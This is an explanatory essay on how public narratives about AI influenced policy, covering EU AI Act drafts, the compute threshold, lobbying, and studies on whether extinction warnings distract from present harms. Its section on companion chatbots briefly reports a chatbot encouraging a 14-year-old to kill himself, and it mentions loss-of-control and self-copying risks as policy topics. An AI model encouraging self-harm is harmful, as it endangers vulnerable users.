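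Each office received one of six emails, all inviting it to an online seminar on AI that December. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's mistaken arrest because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also framed AI differently, some stressing its social and ethical effects and others economic and technological competition.

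The researchers measured whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether anyone registered for or attended the seminar. Compared with the control email, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. This was surprising because people who work on AI policy value technical expertise highly. Ethical emails did as well as economic ones. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that this held regardless of party.

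Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, no incident or election can explain the difference. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of tweets. But its finding is narrower, because a click is a very small commitment, and in many offices an assistant may have made it. The researchers did not measure votes, bills or speeches. The 34% rise is also relative to the response to the control email. If five offices in a hundred had responded to that email, a 34% rise would mean fewer than seven.

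The control email also contained almost nothing about AI, so the experiment mainly shows that politicians' offices respond to substantive material. A think tank sent the emails privately, with no public outcry behind them. A company's lobbyist could send the same story about China, or a different one about the cost of regulation, and might get the same response. The experiment supports the idea that narratives attract officials' attention, but this fits the industry explanation as well as it fits the one based on public warnings.

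Among state legislators in 2021, the emails about a wrongful arrest did no worse than those about competition, so a lack of interest in the ethical side of AI probably doesn't explain the missing effect for ethics in Schiff's tweets. More likely, too few people were tweeting about ethics, or the count was too small to detect a response.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than others. So did offices in well-resourced legislatures, although poorly staffed ones presumably need outside information more. Both findings come from a time when emails about AI were fairly unusual, and politicians who now receive them every day may be harder to interest.

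### The debate after ChatGPT

Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. Coverage rose tenfold from an already high level, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger and focused more on experts and political leaders. This focus makes news coverage a worse measure of public opinion, because an article about a senator's speech is partly a record of what the senator is doing. A researcher who found that such articles came before official action might be measuring the influence of some politicians on others.

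In Sweden, the number of newspaper opinion pieces on AI also rose sharply from January 2023. Bruinsma and colleagues classified the 74 pieces in their collection by the kind of risk they mainly discussed. They found that 31 focused on short-term risks, such as biased policing software, and 11 on long-term risks, which included hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence. The other 32 had no central argument about risk. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. Most of the politicians' pieces were not about risk.

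Very few people wrote the long-term warnings. One mathematician wrote four of them, and none of the computer scientists in the collection wrote any. Bruinsma and colleagues infer that an academic elite, not a political one, is steering the Swedish debate.

In their study, however, leading the debate means writing more articles, and they did not test whether anyone followed. They call their findings preliminary. They also divided the pieces among three readers, so usually only one person decided how to classify each piece. The politicians' silence could mean that the warnings had not reached them, that they regarded AI law as the European Union's business, or that they preferred to talk about jobs and schools.

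*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is the largest source on what politicians themselves have said since ChatGPT's release, covering about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only a small share of the speeches mentioned AI or related technologies, but that share rose by 60%, from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The data start after ChatGPT's release, so they miss any initial jump.

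Chueri and Törnberg then used a language model to classify 5,317 speeches about AI and work. The model's labels for whether a speech belonged in this group matched a human reader's in 97.8% of 538 test cases. Of the responses politicians proposed in these speeches, 55.2% were to promote AI or invest in it, and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. Most of the rest concerned training. Only 2.3% were to compensate people who lose out because of AI.

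Politicians who described AI as a threat to workers leaned strongly towards regulation, and those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. This pattern alone doesn't show that stories about risk lead to rules, because a politician's party largely predicted which description they gave. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, while 80 to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties described an opportunity. Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than those in opposition.

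The parties differed much less in how often they raised AI and work than in what they said about it. Public attention might therefore help explain why politicians everywhere began to talk more about AI, while party programmes explain most of what they said. Chueri and Törnberg do not test whether public attention had this effect, because they measured only politicians' attention. Their findings on the radical right also complicate the idea that politicians follow their supporters. Earlier research found that workers whose jobs are threatened by automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties, yet these parties mostly praise AI. Perhaps their voters have not asked for protection from it.

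R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that fear shaped Congress's debate about AI in 2023, but that the race with China had since become its dominant concern. The institute favours light regulation, so it had reason to welcome the change, but Altman's two Senate appearances fit its account. If Schiff's result for competition still held, public attention had little to do with the shift.

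Party divisions have also grown. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Representative Magaziner recalls Nancy Pelosi saying in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. Members of both parties were then working together on ideas for regulation, but the reporter later found members' views strikingly partisan. A single weekly count for all of Congress, like Schiff's, would now mix groups that may be responding to different people, so Barberá and colleagues' method of matching each party with its own supporters would suit the present Congress better.

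Publicity itself may attract politicians. Eddie Vale, a Democratic consultant, told NOTUS that ambitious politicians love to run "towards the light" when a new technology is in the news. Members of Congress from both parties have introduced hundreds of bills on AI. A politician who wants to be known for an issue gets much of the benefit from introducing a bill, even if it doesn't pass, so public attention could lead to more bills without leading to more laws.

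Congressional hearings are a better measure of official attention than tweets, because they take up members' time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six hearings the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. However, the senators who hear the testimony also choose which witnesses to invite.

Nobody appears to have repeated Schiff's test with data from after ChatGPT's release. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there are relatively few large-scale studies of how people talk about AI. An April 2026 conference paper, *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, analyses speeches and congressional records but concentrates on the president and Congress. One practical obstacle is that X ended free access to its data in 2023. Even with that data, a good repeat would need to replace the hashtag with frequent opinion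 surveys and count hearings or bills by the day. It would also need a separate record of incidents and product launches, to check whether public concern still predicted official activity after accounting for them.

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only politicians' attention, not its effect on regulation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) comes closer by examining whether governments used the comments on AI that they had invited from the public. In March 2024 Alan Davidson, who headed the American agency responsible for telecommunications policy, said it had "listened to concerns" about open-source AI, but he did not say what they were. The agency's report on the subject also did not show how the comments had influenced it. The Australian government did more, matching public concerns with specific measures, such as a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. That is better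 evidence that it listened, although officials can also match concerns to measures they have already chosen. A researcher would need earlier drafts to find out whether the concerns or the measures came first.

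## Whether public stories shaped the text of the EU AI Act

Successive drafts of the EU AI Act are available, some because negotiators leaked them, so researchers can check when a clause was added and what people were saying about AI at the time. Only the European Commission can propose EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each adopt a position and settle their differences in closed talks called trilogues.

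| Text | Prominent public story | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Commission white paper, February 2020 | Biased software in hiring, courts and facial recognition | A plan to regulate AI by level of risk |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | The same, plus the Dutch childcare benefits affair | A list of high-risk uses, with no rules specific to general-purpose models |
| Council position, December 2022 | ChatGPT, then six days old | An article on general-purpose AI, which governments had been discussing for a year |
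| Parliament position, June 2023 | ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement | Duties for all providers of foundation models |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | The Bletchley summit, and Europe's distance behind American companies | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Final law, in force August 2024 | Much the same | The December agreement in legal form |
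| Digital Omnibus, in force July 2026 | Red tape and weak European growth | Later dates for the high-risk duties |

In her second case study, Boine describes the Act as two layers, each built on a different idea of what AI is. Officials wrote the older layer with biased and opaque algorithms in mind. They added the newer one after ChatGPT's release, with help from people who worried about systems as capable as humans.

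### Scandals and the list of high-risk uses

The scandals behind the older layer began around 2016. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Amazon trained a hiring tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority's software wrongly flagged thousands of families, mostly with dual nationality, as benefit cheats. The authority stopped their childcare allowances and demanded repayment, which left many families deep in debt.

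The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, law enforcement and access to public benefits, and Boine says it reads like a catalogue of the scandals. The white paper offers some direct support for this view, since its footnotes cite research on racial and gender bias in facial analysis and in software that predicts reoffending. But the reoffending study concerned young offenders in Catalonia, not COMPAS, so at least some of the concern reached the Commission through European academics. The white paper had also named social security as a possible high-risk area before the Dutch affair brought down the government in January 2021, so the affair was not the origin of that entry, though it may have made it harder to remove.

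The 2021 list also only partly matches the scandals Boine discusses. It included critical infrastructure, which none of those scandals involved, and left out political manipulation, although the Cambridge Analytica affair had been front-page news in 2018. In that affair, a company used the Facebook data of millions of people to target political messages. In 2023, Parliament added AI meant to influence elections.

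Public stories better explain which uses of AI the Act covers than what duties it imposes. The Commission adapted its system of checks from EU product safety law, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A company with a high-risk system has to assess and document it before sale, much as a manufacturer does with a lift or a toy. The story of COMPAS doesn't suggest this remedy, which officials in Brussels had already been using for decades.

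The rules on live facial recognition in public places depended on which institution was drafting them, while campaigners made much the same argument throughout. A leaked version of the white paper included a possible ban of three to five years, which the published version dropped. The 2021 proposal banned police use with exceptions. Parliament voted to remove the exceptions, and national governments got them back in December 2023.

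### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Boine likewise writes that the original draft did not consider such a system. That is true of the 2021 proposal, but governments took up general-purpose AI well before the public did. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary written soon after the December agreement, describes how the Council handled it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed to exclude such systems explicitly. France reversed this in 2022 and extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI. The Council adopted its position under Czech chairmanship on 6 December 2022, leaving the details for later. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter,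 had been asking for such rules since 2021.

ChatGPT influenced Parliament's text more than the Council's because of when it appeared. The Council was finishing its text and had only six days of public debate to draw on, while Parliament was still writing and had six months. The trilogues began only after Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, contrary to Boine's account that they were already under way when ChatGPT appeared. Under the Council's version, a provider could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Parliament placed duties on all providers of foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt to many purposes. ChatGPT doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two institutions often differ on how strict to be.

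Direct evidence also shows that the warnings reached the drafters. On 17 April 2023 twelve members of Parliament, including the two leading the work on the Act, published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist statements and promised rules for very powerful AI. On 11 May Parliament's committees agreed on their text, which included new duties for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes these duties as perhaps the most significant change.

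The duties Parliament proposed had little to do with the letter, and they did not include a pause. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment and democratic government, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. These priorities were closer to those of ordinary newspaper debate, at least if Swedish newspapers are representative. Bruinsma and colleagues found that articles there about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones.

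### Where the computing threshold came from

In the final law, the strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on how much computation was used to train them. Regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must then test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing it.

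A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and falls just under the line.

The Act uses computing power as a proxy for danger because of the scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers set out in January 2020. They found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. The error is roughly proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the computing used, so ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11%. As Boine points out, the Act also relies on two further assumptions, that lower error means greater capability and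 that greater capability means greater risk. The scaling laws don't directly support either assumption. But a company can estimate the computing before it starts training, whereas tests of dangerous abilities were immature in 2023. In *Recital 111* of the final law, the legislators claimed only that computing is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Boine writes only that the AI safety community suggested the computing threshold and that Parliament adopted its reasoning. Parliament voted for the final law, but neither its own position of June 2023 nor the Council's position included a threshold. The idea came up late, during the trilogues, where negotiators discussed figures from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

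A note dated 28 November 2023 from Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed two numerical tests to member governments: 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 10,000 registered business users (Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). By 6 December, negotiators had lowered the first to 10<sup>25</sup> and dropped the second as an automatic test (*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, 2023). They marked their changes against an earlier Commission text, and the Commission had circulated a compromise on 19 November, so the threshold probably entered through Commission and Spanish officials in the last weeks of the talks. The drafts do not record who wanted the lower figure.

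President Biden had used the original figure, 10<sup>26</sup>, in his executive order a month earlier. "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had offered it as an example of a simple rule. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper with academics and independent researchers. So the idea came from the AI safety community, as Boine says, but that community overlapped with the companies.

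Public warnings may still have made the Commission more open to special rules for the most capable models. On 13 September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament. Two months later Commission officials were proposing such rules. The Commission probably introduced the threshold, and the speech shows that its president knew of the warning. It does not show that the warning persuaded anyone there to choose a threshold.

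The description of the risks has a clearer origin. In the November draft, systemic risk meant serious harm to products, capital, services and society, with a mention of national security and public health. A week later, negotiators had added a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Those words come from the Bletchley declaration of 1 November. Most of the other dangers it lists, including easier access to weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, come nearly word for word from a code of conduct the G7 governments had issued on 30 October. The G7 had taken much of its list from promises that seven American companies made to the White House in July.

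This is the best textual evidence that talk of catastrophic risk entered European law. But the influence of the warnings is difficult to separate from that of the industry, because Britain called the summit in a year of public alarm and the companies had already agreed to much of the vocabulary.

The threshold soon became outdated. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, objected on 9 December that it was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. By April 2025 about 30 models did, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Developers had also learned to get more out of smaller models, so a capable model could fall below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments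 had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

### Counting words in official documents

Other researchers have looked for public influence in the language of large collections of documents. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) tracked how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the Act. It combined computer analysis with close reading and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, regional inequality in computing resources, education and AI literacy, and risks that occur at scale.

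Human extinction is not among these themes. The theme of risk at scale does resemble the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and cybersecurity is one of the duties for the largest models. Education and computing resources are mostly budget matters. The comparison can show that officials and journalists came to share certain concerns, but the shared vocabulary doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because both were reacting to the same chatbot and the same bill.

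For *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched the EU's legal database for 15 phrases and collected more than 500 documents from January 2018 to April 2025. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 of them, and its use peaked in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. Only about 15 to 20% of the documents that used the phrase were legal acts, a category in which the researchers include some proposals. They describe ChatGPT as an outside shock that made "safe AI" more urgent, but in their count that phrase was rare and its use was steady from 2019 onwards. This is most likely because officials discussed the new dangers as "systemic risk", which was not one of the 15 phrases.

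*AI Safety* (2024) makes the bolder claim that enthusiasm for AI safety shifted the Act away from protecting people and towards the safety of the AI itself. It contrasts the 2021 draft, which mostly mentions safety alongside health and fundamental rights, with a December 2023 press release from Parliament about ensuring that AI "is safe". But a press release is poor evidence of what a law requires, and the same sentence went on to mention fundamental rights and democracy. The law also still included the high-risk layer.

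*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) found that after the Act passed, EU policy language moved from ethical aspirations to enforcement, documentation and risk assessment, while attention to AI's environmental impact and the future of work declined.

### What companies and governments asked for

OpenAI began lobbying over the Act before most people had heard of the company. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022. In September, it sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The company mainly worried that officials would classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on businesses that put AI to a high-risk use, not on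 those that built the underlying model.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, arguing that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, according to a paper described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed their change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies. The best known of these were Mistral in France, which had a former French digital minister as an adviser, and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main German and French industry associations also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach.

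| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Met, but providers got separate duties |
| Drop an amendment making AI high-risk if its output could pass for human work | OpenAI | Met |
| Exempt AI that only assists, for example by drafting job descriptions or exam questions | OpenAI | Largely met |
| Replace binding rules on foundation models with codes of conduct | France, Germany, Italy | Refused, though codes became a way to show compliance |
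| No sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly met: duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Exempt open-source models | Open-source developers | Largely met, except for copyright duties and models with systemic risk |

OpenAI may have had less influence than its record suggests. An analyst at the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption for assisting tools "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But OpenAI was one of several companies asking for the first item, and legislators had their own reason to grant it, because a general-purpose model does not fit easily into a list of uses. Perrigo was also comparing OpenAI's requests with Parliament's text of June 2023. Six months later, OpenAI's largest model faced duties that no one had proposed when the company wrote its paper.

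The three governments lost on the principle. Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", the news service Agence Europe wrote. But a comparison of the drafts shows a better result for the governments and their companies. Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to reduce risks to society. The final law requires most providers only to document their models, share information with customers and deal with copyright. Even in the last eight days, between the Council of the European Union note and the compromise of 6 December, negotiators lifted the duty to evaluate models from ordinary providers and kept it for those above the threshold, which by Hacker's count were mainly American. Mistral benefited from both the exemption and the threshold, because it gave away most of its early models and trained them well below that level.

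The outcome fits neither simple theory. Legislators imposed binding rules on the most capable models even though three large governments opposed the rules, which is evidence against industry control. But the companies and their governments had a large influence on who had to follow them.

### The code of practice

Legislators left most of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts led the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants. One of these experts was Yoshua Bengio, among the best-known people to warn of human extinction from AI. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

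The warnings had more influence here than on the Act. The safety chapter requires providers of the largest models to always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies therefore have to assess loss of control, which the Act mentions only in a recital. Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the experts moved it to a set of further risks for providers to consider.

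Companies also had good access. Campaign groups complained that the Commission gave model providers separate workshops with the chairs. Still, not all the companies could accept the final code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in another way.

### The delay of 2026

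Most duties for high-risk AI were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The public story before the delay was about economic growth. In September 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, listed complicated digital rules among the causes of Europe's weak competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules that September, and the Commission proposed one on 19 November. Meanwhile, the American government had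 been attacking European digital rules and threatening tariffs.

There was also a practical reason for delay. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were far behind schedule in writing them, which made it hard for companies to prepare. This would have justified some delay even without lobbying, although the same bodies include many industry representatives, and companies used the missing standards as one of their main arguments.

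The companies got a delay of sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for products, less than they had requested. They had also asked for a delay to the rules on general-purpose models, but those started on time in August 2025. Legislators thus postponed the part of the Act that grew out of documented scandals. More than a hundred civil society groups protested against the wider package of changes, but they had no recent equivalent of the Dutch affair to cite, and news about AI was by then largely about chatbots. In the same amendment, legislators responded to more recent outrage by banning "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

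### What the two layers leave out

Boine uses companion chatbots to show what a law can miss when it is built from the stories of its time. On services such as Character.AI, people talk to invented characters designed to behave like friends or lovers. A 14-year-old boy formed a romantic relationship with one such character and killed himself after it encouraged him to do so. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI in schools and at work, but not a chatbot that a teenager turns to for comfort at home.

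The newer layer does little to cover companion services, which often run on modest models, far below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Some may fall below 10<sup>23</sup>, the Commission's guideline for counting as a general-purpose model. The Commission raised that figure from the 10<sup>22</sup> in its draft guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A popular companion would also fit badly under the definition of systemic risk, which is limited to dangers specific to the most advanced models. The danger of a companion comes from the product's design and the user's loneliness, neither of which requires more computing power.

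Boine fairly calls this an escape from the strictest scrutiny, but some of the Act's rules still apply to such products. Providers must tell people they are talking to a machine, and the Act prohibits AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could try to use that ban against a companion service, but would have to prove the exploitation after it happened, whereas providers of high-risk systems must deal with risks before sale.

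She also says that neither story anticipated the problem, though it was already in the news. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children. In March, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Parliament's committees agreed on their text six weeks later. They were adding rules for foundation models at the time, and the pause letter, ChatGPT's popularity and an existing debate in the Council all drew their attention to the models rather than the products built on them. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list on its own, but only within the existing areas, so a category for companion chatbots would need another amendment from Parliament and the Council.

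## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings argue that talk of hypothetical catastrophes draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The neglect they complain of is similar to the AI Act's neglect of companion chatbots.

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors argued that warnings of extinction crowd out present harms, writing in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made similar arguments that month, and Kaltheuner wanted people to concentrate on misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Some people in the industry agreed. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention, and his company was campaigning against rules for the most capable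 models.

The charge combines two claims. The first is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about biased hiring software or deepfakes. The second is that officials and funders will spend time and money on extinction that they would otherwise spend on present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, made the second claim in October 2023 when she said that people who put hypothetical harms above existing ones shift "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

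Warnings of extinction could reduce public concern about present harms without reducing the time lawmakers spend on them, or the reverse. Voters can worry about both dangers at once, but a committee can't spend the same morning on both.

### What extinction headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential threats, one about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style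 of the *New York Times* so that all three groups would read text in the same style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing several possible effects, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. If extinction stories distract people from immediate risks, participants who had read these stories should have rated those risks lower than the control group did.

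| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Difference from the control group after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
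| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values.

Six of the seven differences are increases, including the only statistically significant one. Participants had also taken in what they read, since the extinction headlines raised their rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the June experiment considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

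The exception is the May result for impact, which fits the distraction claim and only just misses significance, but it did not recur in June. A rough calculation from the reported June figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But only the May experiment had British participants, so the researchers have not ruled out a modest effect in Britain.

Participants also read only five headlines, once, and answered immediately, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years. They could rate every risk highly, since ratings didn't force them to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their published test of distraction on the ratings. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term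 risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Swedish newspapers turned towards short-term risks after ChatGPT's release, which is another reason to doubt the first claim.

### Whether officials neglected present harms

These experiments cannot settle the second claim, because participants did not have to allocate money or legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

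Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state precisely the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, critics think such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk was the cause, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They found most of the argument unsupported. For example, they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing risks down.

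Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI addressed present harms, and that the governor who vetoed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk signed several bills on deepfakes. They concede that some trade-offs are real. On some accounts of existential risk, for instance, the effort a developer spends removing bias from training data would do nothing to reduce that risk.

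One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not neutral. The larger problem is that their examples only show officials still acting on present harms. The charge is that officials would have done more if nobody had warned of extinction, which nobody can observe directly.

Counts of official documents at least show how much space each risk gets. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and executive orders, from January 2020 to January 2026. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those also described specific measures in detail. One document can appear in several rows of this selection.

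| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
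| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI that pursues its own goals, the risk at the centre of most extinction warnings. More than twice as many mention discrimination, and more than four times as many mention fraud. It therefore seems unlikely that fear of losing control has pushed those two subjects out of federal policy. This conclusion is less certain if catastrophe is defined more broadly, because dangerous capabilities and weapons each come up more often than discrimination.

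Federal documents give some present harms very little space. They mention inequality and worse jobs about as rarely as they mention AI escaping control, and they almost never include detailed measures on the environment. But if a more popular subject has displaced these harms, it is more likely to be computer security than extinction. MIT researchers who classified a wider collection of about 1,000 mostly American documents suggest that officials prefer to address risks similar to those they already regulate, such as security and privacy.

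The counts are approximate. A language model classified the documents, and MIT warns that it tends to find coverage where there is none. The researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents before using it. The collection also mixes enacted laws with proposals and usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, which may make discrimination look more neglected than it is. More importantly, Hung and colleagues give one total for six years, so their figures can't show whether one subject displaced another over time. A proper test would compare the years before and after spring 2023, and would measure hearing time, staff and budgets, which are much scarcer than documents.

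Some of the funding evidence does cover the periods before and after the extinction statement. In August 2023, three months after the statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Gebru's research institute received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan their grants months ahead, so these decisions may predate the warnings, and private donors may behave differently from finance ministries. But the warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for the critics.

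The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe and one was on democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with the wider harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, where governments concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. However, Britain had created the summit to discuss the most advanced AI, so discrimination might not have received more of the agenda even without the warnings of extinction.

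### Whether extinction warnings mobilise anyone

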